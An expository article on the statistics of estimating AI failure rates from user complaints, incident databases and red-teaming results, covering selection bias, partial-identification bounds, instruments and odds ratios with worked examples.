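# What user reports and red teaming can show about AI failure rates

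## How failures enter a dataset, and when the route can be ignored

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of a stated set of uses (conversations, agent runs, decisions) in which the system fails. Developers, regulators and insurers have reasons to want this number, but they can rarely observe it because nobody checks every use. They usually have a collection of known failures from user complaints, published incident reports, and testers who deliberately try to make the system fail (red teaming). Such a collection shows that a failure can happen. To estimate whether it happens once in ten uses or once in a million, they also need to know how the cases entered the collection, and usually nobody recorded that.

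### Three routes into a dataset

A complaint starts when a user notices that something went wrong. The user must then blame the system rather than, say, their own instructions, find a button or form, and decide that complaining is worth the trouble. Then someone at the company must read the complaint and confirm the failure.

Users rarely press the feedback button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines the logs of 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks they had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns, and rated about 200 of those turns (0.6 percent) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes an older chatbot deployment in which a lack of feedback did not mean a message was good. Users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2 percent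 of the chatbot's messages, but paid raters who reviewed 6,207 messages without feedback judged only 82.5 percent of them good.

Attempts to confirm reported failures can also miss real ones. In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. At first the company had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The faults turned out to be real, and one came from an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code.

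*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters between a harm and its entry in a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of all cases passed each filter, one in 64 would be included. Some cases are more likely to pass than others. The paper contrasts a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user, which spreads on social media and has a good chance of inclusion, with a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually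 replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

In adversarial search, a tester decides what kind of failure to look for, writes inputs that seem likely to produce it, and keeps trying until one works or time runs out. The tester must then recognize the result as a failure and write it up. Because testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, their success rate does not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. A failure that no tester thinks to look for cannot enter the dataset this way, however often users encounter it.

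In practice, a single dataset can contain failures that entered by different routes. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalog, for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries, three of which were reports of safety tests.

### One count, many rates

Exposure, the number of uses in which a failure could have occurred, is the denominator of the failure rate. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives three possible units of exposure for AI in hospitals: every model output, every clinical decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. The same harms yield a different rate under each unit.

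The reporting probability is the chance that a given use enters the dataset through a complaint, report or search. With these terms, the number of confirmed failures in a file of complaints follows from simple counting:

verified reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability of failures

The number of failures that enter a dataset equals the exposure times the failure rate times the reporting probability. Suppose an AI assistant's exposure is 1,000,000 conversations in a month. Users send in 2,000 complaints, and reviewers confirm a failure in 1,000 of them. Dividing 1,000 by 1,000,000 shows that the failure rate times the reporting probability is 0.001, but many pairs of values give that product.

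| Share of failures that users report | Failures in the month | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 500 | 500,000 | 50% |

An assistant that fails in one of every hundred conversations and one that fails in half of them could produce the same set of complaints. Without some assumption about reporting, the complaint counts are consistent with any failure rate from 0.1 to 99.9 percent.

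Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Santoro points out that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Doubling any factor in the equation above doubles the count.

City governments also face this problem. New York and Chicago rely on residents to report fallen trees and broken pipes, and a neighborhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves that nobody can separate these two explanations using a list with only one report per incident. The paper therefore uses duplicate reports. The first report establishes that a tree has fallen, and the rate of further reports about the same tree shows how readily people in that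 area report. This method needs several witnesses to one event, and a private conversation with an AI assistant normally has only one.

If nobody verifies the complaints, how often people complain when nothing has gone wrong is also unknown. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) model individual reports with separate probabilities for true and false ones, and note that reporting data alone do not yield direct estimates of either. They can still compare groups of users if they assume something about reporting. Suppose no group's ratio of reports to actual harms exceeds the average by more than 25 percent. A group that sends in 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict must then have a harm rate at least 1.4 times the average. This result depends heavily on the assumption, which has to come from a source other than the reports.

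### When selection is ignorable

Statisticians treat the complaint file as a missing-data problem. For 998,000 of the million conversations, we don't know whether the system failed. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing, and his theory sorts missing data into three kinds. A textbook section, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, explains them with a weighing scale. If the battery dies, some weights are missing by chance, and the data are "missing completely at random". If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, but someone recorded the surface each time and the failures are otherwise random, the data are "missing at random", a confusing name for gaps that a recorded feature accounts for. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the gaps depend on the weight being measured, and the data are "missing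 not at random".

Bad luck and soft surfaces are both cases of ignorable selection, which means that after the analyst adjusts for recorded features, selection does not depend on whether the system failed. Selection is non-ignorable when, after that adjustment, it still depends on the failure or on unrecorded causes tied to it.

If users were equally likely to complain after a failure and after a success, the 2,000 complaints would be a random sample of the million conversations. Half of the complaints proved to be real failures, so the failure rate would be about 50 percent. The last row of the table shows this case, with 1,000 complaints from 500,000 failures and 1,000 from 500,000 successes. Hardly anyone would believe that real users behave this way. If the true rate is 1 percent, users complain after one failure in 10 and one success in 990, so the reporting ratio, which is the probability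 of reporting a failure divided by the probability of reporting a success, is 99.

Random sampling makes selection ignorable by design, because the person drawing the sample sets every case's chance of selection and knows that it is above zero. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) notes that a sample of volunteers lacks this protection. The same is true of a sample of complaints, because the people who make them are volunteers.

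### What reweighting needs

If a recorded feature explains who reports, an analyst can correct the sample by reweighting it, giving each case a weight of one over its probability of selection. For example, a programming conversation with a 1 in 5 chance of entering the file counts as five. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed cases divided by the total weight of all cases.

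Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations, 500 about programming and 500 about cooking. It fails in 100 of the programming conversations and 50 of the cooking ones, so the true failure rate is 15 percent. Programmers give feedback on one conversation in 5 and cooks on one in 50, and within each topic, users are equally likely to give feedback whether or not the assistant failed. The feedback dataset then holds 100 programming conversations with 20 failures, and 10 cooking conversations with one failure. The raw failure rate is 21 out of 110, or 19 percent, which is too high because programming conversations are over-represented. Weighting each programming conversation by 5 and each cooking conversation by 50 gives 20 × 5 + 1 × 50 = 150 failures out of a total weight of 1,000, which is the true rate of 15 percent.

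To do this, the analyst needed the number of conversations on each topic, including those without feedback. Outsiders often lack such data. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers. Researchers have no individual records of the people who did not take part, so they cannot estimate the weights. A researcher who has only a file of complaints has the same problem. The developer has full logs and can count the cooks who left no feedback.

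Now suppose that users are more likely to give feedback after a failure, while the amount of feedback on each topic stays the same. Programmers give feedback on 50 of their 100 failed conversations and 50 of their 400 successful ones. Cooks give feedback on 5 of their 50 failures and 5 of their 450 successes. The developer again sees 100 pieces of feedback from programmers and 10 from cooks, and so computes the same weights of 5 and 50. The estimate becomes 50 × 5 + 5 × 50 = 500 failures out of 1,000 conversations, or 50 percent, although the true failure rate is still 15 percent. The weights match the overall rate of feedback on each topic, but they are wrong because within each topic failures were more likely than successes to produce feedback. Measuring that difference would require knowing which of the conversations without feedback had failed.

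Real complaints probably look more like this second case, partly because people report severe failures more often. Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers report hazardous incidents at substantially higher rates than harmless ones, and people who lose a day's work to a bad answer are presumably readier to complain than people who spot a wrong date. A conversation's topic can be read from the logs, but nobody knows how severe a failure is until somebody has found it.

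Whether users notice a failure is even harder to adjust for. As Nam and colleagues point out about their own measure of satisfaction, a user may be happy with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. Such failures go unreported because they look like successes. If no user can detect a kind of failure, its reporting probability is zero, and reweighting can't correct for its absence because the dataset contains no cases of it to weight.

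What users express also depends on temperament, and Nam and colleagues mention personality and stress among the influences. This doesn't bias the estimated failure rate if grumpy and patient users meet failures equally often, but it does if one group meets them more often. Suppose half of all conversations come from demanding users, who bring harder tasks and see the assistant fail 20 percent of the time, against 5 percent for everyone else. The true failure rate is 12.5 percent. If demanding users also give feedback nine times as often, whatever the outcome, the failure rate in the feedback is 18.5 percent. Recording which users are demanding would fix this, but few logs have a field for it.

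The resulting errors can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) puts the possible gap between a plain average of user ratings and true quality at 40 to 50 percentage points.

### Why more reports do not help

It would be natural to hope that a large enough pile of complaints settles the matter. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why it does not. For any dataset that covers a fraction f of a population, the average in the data differs from the average in the population by exactly

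error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The first term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a case's value and whether the case is in the dataset. For complaints, it is positive if failed conversations are more likely than successful ones to draw a complaint. The middle term shrinks as the data cover more of the population. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, which measures how much it varies. The formula follows from algebra alone and holds for any way of collecting data, provided that the recorded values are correct.

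Random sampling keeps ρ at around one over the square root of the population size, which is why a poll of a thousand random people works about as well for a large country as for a town. When people volunteer, ρ isn't guaranteed to be that small. If it stays fixed as the population grows, the error grows relative to that of a random sample of the same size.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters, who were very slightly less likely to report their preference. If all the polls together had reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, that correlation would have made their combined result as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Trump voters' probability of reporting would have been just a tenth of a percentage point lower than everyone else's.

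Complaints about an AI system are likely to have a far larger defect. If the true failure rate among the million conversations is 1 percent, the 50 percent share of failures among the complaints is 49 points too high. If the business grew tenfold and people behaved the same way, there would be 10 million conversations, 20,000 complaints and 10,000 verified failures. The share would still be 50 percent, and every row of the earlier table would still fit. Only the usual margin of error would change, shrinking from about 2.2 points to 0.7 around the wrong number. As Meng writes, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The raw share among 20,000 complaints is a worse estimate of the failure rate than the result of checking a single conversation drawn at random, which would have an expected squared error of about 0.01, compared with 0.24 for the complaints.

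Size does help when the data cover nearly everything. A sample of 99 percent of a population gives almost no error even with some bias, but *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), the blog post that makes this point, warns against applying it to data that are merely big. Meng calculates that with a ρ of 0.05, even answers from half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than 400 random ones. The exception for near-complete data does not apply to the complaints in the example, which cover 0.2 percent of conversations.

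Weights can reduce ρ, and Meng accepts that they often lower the error. He thinks they are unlikely to bring it down to the level of random sampling, because analysts have to estimate the weights, and a small mistake in a small probability causes a large mistake in the weight. In the cooking example, one more failure in the file would have raised the estimate from 15 to 20 percent.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the complaints alone, either, because it compares cases inside the dataset with cases outside it, and the complaints cover only the cases inside. Pollsters can calculate ρ after an election, when the official count shows how far off they were. There is no such count for an AI assistant unless somebody examines conversations that drew no complaint.

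## Bounds on the failure rate from weak assumptions about reporting

Complaints omit failures that nobody reported, but they still rule out some failure rates. An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest rates that fit the data, then add assumptions about reporting one at a time and see how much each narrows the range. Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski began developing it in 1989 (Molinari, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020). In one problem he studied, researchers interview homeless people and return six months later to learn who has found a home, but can locate only some of them.

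### The range without assumptions

Let N be the number of uses, M the number of reports, and F the number of reports in which reviewers verified a failure. Then

failure rate = (F + failures among the N − M unreported uses) / N

The only unknown quantity is the number of failures among the unreported uses. It can't be lower than zero or higher than N − M, so

F / N ≤ failure rate ≤ (F + N − M) / N

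For the assistant with 1,000,000 conversations, 2,000 complaints and 1,000 verified failures, this gives Manski's worst-case bounds of 0.1 and 99.9 percent. The bounds are "sharp", meaning that every rate between them fits the data, so no other calculation with the same data can narrow the range. Its width is (N − M)/N, the share of uses that nobody examined. To reduce the width to ten percentage points, the developer would have to check 900,000 conversations.

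Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratories tested few people, mostly those with symptoms. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated that Illinois had tested about 0.5 percent of its population by April 6, 2020. Without assumptions about the untested, the range of possible infection rates was therefore at least 99.5 percentage points wide.

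Comparing two versions of a system is harder still, because the uncertainty from unchecked conversations in each group adds up. Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to an old or a new version and can check only 90 percent of each group's conversations. Of those, 5 percent fail with the old version and 3 percent with the new one. The failure rate across all conversations is then 4.5 to 14.5 percent for the old version and 2.7 to 12.7 percent for the new. The new version could be better by as much as 11.8 points or worse by as much as 8.2. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the general formula for this range, whose width is the sum of the two unchecked shares, here 20 points.

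All of this requires knowing N, the exposure. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists Manski's bounds among the methods that could be applied to incident databases. But without a figure for exposure, an analyst can't calculate even F/N from such a database.

### Two assumptions about who reports

The weakest useful assumption is that users are at least as likely to report a failure as a success, meaning the reporting ratio is at least 1. Failures then make up at least as large a share of complaints as of all conversations, so the failure rate can't exceed F/M. In the example, this lowers the upper bound from 99.9 to 50 percent and leaves the lower bound at 0.1 percent.

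Manski and Molinari made the same assumption about infection tests because patients usually needed symptoms or close contact with a known case to get tested. Infection was therefore very probably more common among the tested than among the untested. A button labeled "Report a problem" similarly supports the assumption for an AI assistant. A developer could get more direct evidence by giving volunteers a mix of correct answers and answers with planted errors, then comparing how often they report each.

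The assumption can fail even when users who notice a failure are much more likely to complain than satisfied users are. Suppose the assistant fails in 600,000 of a million conversations, mostly by giving plausible wrong answers, and users notice only 10,000 of these failures. They report one in 10 of those they notice, or 1,000 failures, and also send 1,000 mistaken complaints about the 400,000 successes. Overall, users report one failure in 600 but one success in 400, and the true failure rate of 60 percent is above the supposed maximum. Mistaken complaints can cause the same problem even if users notice every failure, for example if many users object when the assistant correctly refuses a dangerous request.

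A stronger assumption is that users report at least some minimum share of failures. If they report at least one failure in 50, the 1,000 verified failures imply at most 50,000 failures in total, so the failure rate is at most 5 percent. In general, if c is the minimum share, the upper bound is F/(N × c).

| Assumption about reporting | Range for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1% to 99.9% |
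| users report failures at least as readily as successes | 0.1% to 50% |
| users report at least 1 failure in 50 | 0.1% to 5% |

Users complain about one conversation in 500 overall, so assuming that they report failures at least as readily as successes is the same as assuming that they report at least one failure in 500. A minimum reporting rate for failures lowers the upper bound on the failure rate below 50 percent only if it is higher than one in 500.

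To support a minimum reporting rate of one in 50, the developer needs failures that it learned about without users' help. Server logs might show that the assistant crashed in 6,000 conversations and that 300 of those users complained, which is one in 20 and well above the minimum. But everyone notices a crash, and users may miss many other failures. If users notice only a tenth of all failures and report one in 20 of those, they report one in 200 overall, and the upper bound rises to 20 percent. The developer could instead bound only the rate of failures that users notice. A minimum based on crashes is easier to defend for these, but the resulting bound doesn't cover errors that users miss.

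Knowledge of hidden failures can also raise the lower bound. Manski and Molinari illustrate this with a guess by Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, that 25 to 50 percent of infected people had no symptoms. Fauci said he had no data for this yet, and Manski and Molinari do not endorse it. If the guess is right and everyone tested had symptoms, the infections found were at most three quarters of the total, and the lower bound rises by a third. Likewise, if users miss at least a quarter of an assistant's failures, 1,000 verified failures imply at least 1,333 failures, or a failure rate of at least 0.13 percent.

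### When reviewers or users are wrong

So far we have assumed that every verdict on a complaint is correct. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) works out what an analyst can still conclude when some records are wrong and nobody knows which ones.

Suppose each complaint concerns a real conversation, but reviewers may have wrongly confirmed or rejected up to a share λ of the complaints. The number of real failures among the complaints then lies between F − λM and F + λM. If up to 10 percent of the 2,000 verdicts may be wrong, between 800 and 1,200 of the complaints concern real failures. The lower bound on the failure rate falls to 0.08 percent. If users report failures at least as readily as successes, the upper bound rises from 50 to 60 percent. If half the verdicts may be wrong, all 1,000 verified failures could be mistakes, so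 the lower bound is zero and the complaints no longer show that the assistant has ever failed. The upper bound is then 100 percent, because the 1,000 rejected complaints could all have been justified.

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Manski and Horowitz with the first formal definition of such a breakdown point, the level of error at which the data no longer rule out any logically possible value. If nobody reviews the complaints, the lower bound on failures depends on how many complaints could be false. For example, 2,000 complaints imply at least 1,400 failures if at most 30 percent are false, but the lower bound falls to zero if all of them could be.

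This is the "corrupted" case, in which errors may depend on the truth. In the "contaminated" case, errors are unrelated to the genuine data. Suppose a spam program wrote up to 200 of the 2,000 complaints, and reviewers judged the rest correctly. If all 200 are among the 1,000 apparent failures, 800 of the 1,800 genuine complaints describe failures, or 44 percent. If all 200 are among the rejected complaints, the share is 1,000 out of 1,800, or 56 percent. This range is narrower than the 40 to 60 percent that resulted from wrong verdicts on the same number of complaints. Complaints from a rival or an organized campaign would not count as contamination in this sense if the people who wrote them chose which answers to attack.

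Reviewers may be much better at avoiding false alarms than at recognizing every real failure. Manski and Molinari made a similar assumption about COVID-19 tests: that positive results were correct, but 10 to 40 percent of negative results were wrong. In Illinois, 19.5 percent of the people tested by April 6 had positive results. If 40 percent of the remaining 80.5 percent were also infected, the infection rate among those tested was 51.7 percent. This was also the upper bound for the whole state, because they assumed that infection was no more common among the untested.

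Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objects that the upper bound depends mostly on the 40 percent assumption. Under it, the upper bound could never fall below 40 percent, even if every test came back negative. Stoye instead assumes that tests detect between 70 and 95 percent of infections among the people tested, a range he takes from the medical literature. By his formula, the upper bound for Illinois would be 19.5/0.7, or about 28 percent.

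The same choice matters for complaints. Suppose reviewers had verified only 100 of the 2,000. If up to 40 percent of the 1,900 rejected complaints describe real failures, the complaints could include 860 failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 43 percent. If reviewers recognize at least 70 percent of the real failures they see, the complaints include at most 143, and the bound is about 7 percent. The 43 percent figure implies that reviewers miss about seven of every eight real failures, although both assumptions sound cautious. A developer can test how well reviewers recognize failures by adding known ones to their queue, whereas the share of rejected complaints that are justified changes with the mix of complaints.

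### Changing how readily people report

An instrument is something that changes how readily people report failures but has no effect on whether the system fails. Because the failure rate is the same at every setting of the instrument, it must lie where the ranges calculated for all the settings overlap.

Suppose a developer picks 20,000 conversations at random. After the final answer, it asks half the users whether anything went wrong and the other half whether the assistant solved their problem. Reviewers check every conversation in which the user replies, and this time they make no mistakes.

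| Question to users | Conversations | Verified failures | Verified successes | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anything go wrong? | 10,000 | 600 | 100 | 6% to 99% |
| Did this solve your problem? | 10,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 1% to 70% |

The two ranges overlap from 6 to 70 percent. This interval is narrower than either range and requires no assumption about which users reply. Asking about problems revealed failures, which raised the lower bound, and asking about solutions revealed successes, which lowered the upper bound.

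An instrument can also show that an assumption is false. If users who were asked about solutions had been at least as likely to reply after a failure as after a success, the failure rate could be at most 100 out of 3,100, or 3.2 percent. But the other group shows that the rate is at least 6 percent, so the assumption about replies must be wrong for that question. Molinari's review points out that the data can never contradict the assumption of ignorable selection on its own, so an analyst who simply assumes it cannot detect such an error.

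When researchers can't randomize, they look for natural instruments. Molinari describes a study of heart catheters in intensive care that used the day of admission. Doctors were less likely to insert a catheter at weekends, and the day a patient arrived plausibly had no other connection with survival. For an AI assistant, a redesigned feedback button might work as an instrument, but only if the model, the users and their tasks stayed the same when the button changed. Even a randomized prompt for feedback can fail as an instrument if it appears in the middle of a conversation, because it may change what the user asks next.

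### Which uses fail more often

A developer may also want to know which uses of an AI system fail more often. Complaints can sometimes show this even when the overall failure rate is unknown. The method comes from case-control studies in medicine, where researchers recruit most of the people who have a disease and a small fraction of those who don't.

The odds ratio is the measure that can remain accurate despite such lopsided sampling. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio compares the odds in conversations that have some feature with the odds in those that lack it. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 percent. Users attach a long document in 100,000 of the million conversations, and 4,000 of these fail, as do 6,000 of the other 900,000. The odds ratio is (4,000/96,000) / (6,000/894,000), or about 6.2.

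If users report one failure in 10 and one success in 990, whether or not there was a long document, the complaints contain 400 failures and 97 successes with long documents, and 600 failures and 903 successes without. The odds ratio is still 6.2, because reporting divides both failure counts by 10 and both success counts by 990.

Other comparisons, such as the ratio of failure rates, can be wrong. Among the complaints, 80 percent of conversations with long documents and 40 percent of the others failed, a ratio of 2. The true failure rates are 4 percent and 0.67 percent, a ratio of 6. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (Coston and Kennedy, 2022) explains that average risk differences and risk ratios are not identified when sampling depends on the outcome.

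The odds ratio is also wrong if the feature affects how much more likely people are to report a failure than a success. If users with long documents report one in five failures and nothing else changes, the odds ratio among the complaints doubles to 12.4.

Unrecorded severity can distort the odds ratio in a similar way, even if the feature has no direct effect on reporting. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 failures are severe, and users report a quarter of the severe failures and one in 16 of the mild ones, whether or not a long document is involved. If 1,600 of the severe failures involve long documents, users report 550 failures with long documents and 450 without, and the odds ratio is 11.4.

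| What affects reporting | Reported failures, with / without document | Reported successes, with / without document | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure only | 400 / 600 | 97 / 903 | 6.2 |
| failure and the document | 800 / 600 | 97 / 903 | 12.4 |
| failure and its severity | 550 / 450 | 97 / 903 | 11.4 |

*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives the general rule that the odds ratio in the selected cases equals the true odds ratio multiplied by a term for the interaction between feature and outcome. Here that term is the reporting ratio for conversations with long documents divided by the reporting ratio for the rest. If people with long documents reported both failures and successes twice as often as other people, the term would be 1 and the odds ratio among reported conversations would equal the true one.

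An analyst who doesn't know the size of that term may still know its direction. If the feature and the failure both make reporting more likely, and having both adds nothing beyond their separate effects, the odds ratio in the file is a lower bound on the true one. Jiang and Ding apply this to a study of sudden infant death that found an odds ratio of 1.42 for mothers who had taken antibiotics in pregnancy. The true odds ratio is at least that high if the conditions hold. The doubled reporting of failures with long documents violates these conditions, which is why 12.4 is too high.

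An analyst needs some idea of the overall failure rate to turn an odds ratio back into failure rates. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, show how to do this when the overall rate is known only within a range. In an example they take from Manski, 60 percent of people with heart disease smoke, compared with 49 percent of healthy people. If nobody knows how common heart disease is, smoking could multiply the risk by 1 to 1.57 and add 0 to 11 percentage points. If between 5 and 15 percent of people have heart disease, smoking multiplies the risk by 1.46 to 1.53 and adds 2.1 to 5.6 points.

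The same calculation works for the assistant, provided that only failure affects reporting. Assuming that users report at least one failure in 50 gave a range of 0.1 to 5 percent for the overall failure rate. The rate is then between 0.4 and 18 percent with long documents and between 0.07 and 3.4 percent without them. Both ranges are wide, but the rate with long documents is always 5.3 to 6.2 times as high as the rate without them. The developer could therefore be confident that the assistant fails more often with long documents, even though the overall failure rate is uncertain by a factor of 50.

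### Sampling error is a separate matter

None of the width of these ranges comes from small samples. Manski and Molinari give no margins of error for their bounds because their data cover every test carried out. The 2,000 complaints are also a complete count for the month, so the range of 0.1 to 5 percent has no margin of error either.

Checking only some of the complaints adds sampling error. Suppose reviewers draw 200 of the 2,000 at random and verify 100 failures. The share of real failures among all the complaints is then about 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 43 to 57 percent. King and Zeng recommend reporting a range from the lower confidence limit of the lower bound to the upper confidence limit of the upper bound. The range of 0.1 to 5 percent then becomes 0.09 to 5.7 percent. Checking the other 1,800 complaints would remove only that small extension.

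Tudball and colleagues add that an interval built to cover the whole range 95 percent of the time will cover the true value at least that often, and usually more often. The interval is therefore wider than necessary for someone who cares only about the true value.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

King and Zeng report that applied researchers have been reluctant to use Manski's bounds for case-control data. They suspect this is partly because the method ignores whatever researchers know about how common the outcome is. The bounds on the risk ratio always include 1 and those on the risk difference always include 0, so they can never rule out "no effect", however strong the relationship in the data.

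Tudball and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method that assumes only limits on each case's probability of selection. Suppose every conversation has between a 1 in 5,000 and a 1 in 20 chance of entering the complaint file. Weighting failures as heavily as possible and successes as lightly as possible, and then the reverse, gives a range of 0.4 to 99.6 percent for the failure rate. Tudball and colleagues narrow such ranges with facts about the population, but here, requiring the weights to add up to the known million conversations still leaves a range of 2 to 98 percent.

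Manski and Molinari found ranges about 50 percentage points wide for infection rates. They wrote that, with the available data, only stronger assumptions could narrow these ranges. They saw no credible basis for adding any, and invited readers who did to work out the consequences. They thought it would be better to collect better data, above all through random testing.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. King and Zeng get their narrow range by assuming that between 5 and 15 percent of people have heart disease, and they ask researchers to state and justify such assumptions. Their objection is a good reason to use real knowledge, but it doesn't support a single figure that rests on a guess about reporting. In the assistant's case, the upper bound falls from 99.9 to 5 percent only because of the assumption that users report at least one failure in 50, and anyone who doubts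 that assumption should also doubt the 5 percent.

Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital requires an assistant to fail in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. It can reject this assistant without any assumption about reporting, because the lower bound is 0.1 percent, as long as the verified failures are real. A company that can tolerate failures in 10 percent of conversations could accept the assistant if it trusts the assumed minimum reporting rate of one in 50. A limit of 1 percent falls inside the range, so the range doesn't show whether the assistant meets it.

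Wide bounds answered some questions in the pandemic. Among confirmed cases in Italy, 12.5 percent had died by April 6, 2020, but Manski and Molinari showed that the death rate among all infected people up to that date was at most 8.6 percent. By mid-April, Stoye's bounds put Italy's infection fatality rate well above that of influenza, while some commentators were suggesting that the two were similar.

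The difference between two error rates can sometimes be estimated even when each rate can only be bounded. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received a computer-generated risk assessment in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judges' error rate is unknown with or without the assessment, because nobody can see how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released without it. But random assignment makes the total share of defendants who would have misbehaved the same in both groups, apart from chance, so this unknown share cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The assessments did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. For a system that followed the assessments with no judge involved, which the experiment did not test, Ben-Michael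 and colleagues could only calculate bounds, but these were narrow enough to show that it would have made significantly more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes.

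## How strong selection must be to change a conclusion

If users report failures at least as readily as successes, the assistant's failure rate is at most 50 percent. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a number for how much more readily users report failures, then varies it to see how the estimated failure rate changes. The analyst can also start from a conclusion and calculate how strong selection must be to overturn it.

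The reverse calculation became famous in the debate about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that genes might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that, if smoking did no harm, a genetic predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference (recounted in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). A link that strong seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case against smoking.

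### From the reporting ratio to the failure rate

Let p be the failure rate, and suppose users report failures with probability r₁ and successes with probability r₀. The reporting ratio κ is r₁/r₀. Out of N uses, the reports contain N × p × r₁ failures and N × (1 − p) × r₀ successes. Dividing the first number by the second cancels N and leaves

odds of failure among reports = κ × odds of failure among all uses

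The 2,000 complaints about the assistant contain 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes, so the odds of failure among reports are 1. The odds among all conversations are then 1/κ, and the failure rate is 1/(1 + κ).

| Reporting ratio κ | Failure rate | Share of failures that users report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1 in 91 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1 in 10 |

A failure rate of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99, so the complaints fit a rate of 1 percent or less only if users are at least 99 times as likely to report a failure as a success. That makes 99 the tipping point for the claim that the assistant fails in at most 1 percent of conversations. The tipping point is 9 for a limit of 10 percent and 9,999 for the hospital that tolerates one failure in 10,000 conversations. The hospital's tipping point is impossible to reach here, because κ would be only 999 even if users reported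 every failure.

Reviewers' mistakes can change the tipping point. If reviewers may have misjudged up to 10 percent of the complaints, real failures make up between 40 and 60 percent of them, and the κ needed for a failure rate of 1 percent is between 66 and 149.

Because N cancels, an outsider who has the complaints but doesn't know the exposure can still use the formula. However, it also requires reports of successes. Most incident databases list only failures, so the odds of failure in them are infinite whatever the true failure rate, and no value of κ can recover that rate.

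The formula also works separately for each type of use. In the earlier example with programmers and cooks, reweighting gave a failure rate of 50 percent when the true rate was 15 percent. Half of the feedback on each topic concerned failures, but κ was 4 for programmers and 9 for cooks. Dividing the odds of failure in the feedback by κ gives failure rates of 20 percent for programmers and 10 percent for cooks, which combine to the correct 15 percent overall.

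Comparisons between versions can have much lower tipping points. Suppose that after an update, the share of complaints that prove to be real failures falls from 50 to 40 percent. The odds that a complaint is a real failure have fallen by a third, from 1 to 0.67. If κ stayed the same, the odds of failure also fell by a third, and the developer can conclude that the update helped without knowing κ's value. But if κ fell by a third, the failure rate didn't change. That could easily happen if the new version's mistakes are harder to spot.

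### Limits on each case's chance of selection

κ compares averages. An analyst may instead have a view about individual cases, for example that no conversation is more than four times as likely as another to enter the dataset. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, showed how to turn such limits into a range for a population average. They applied the method to needles from a syringe tracking and testing program in New Haven, Connecticut.

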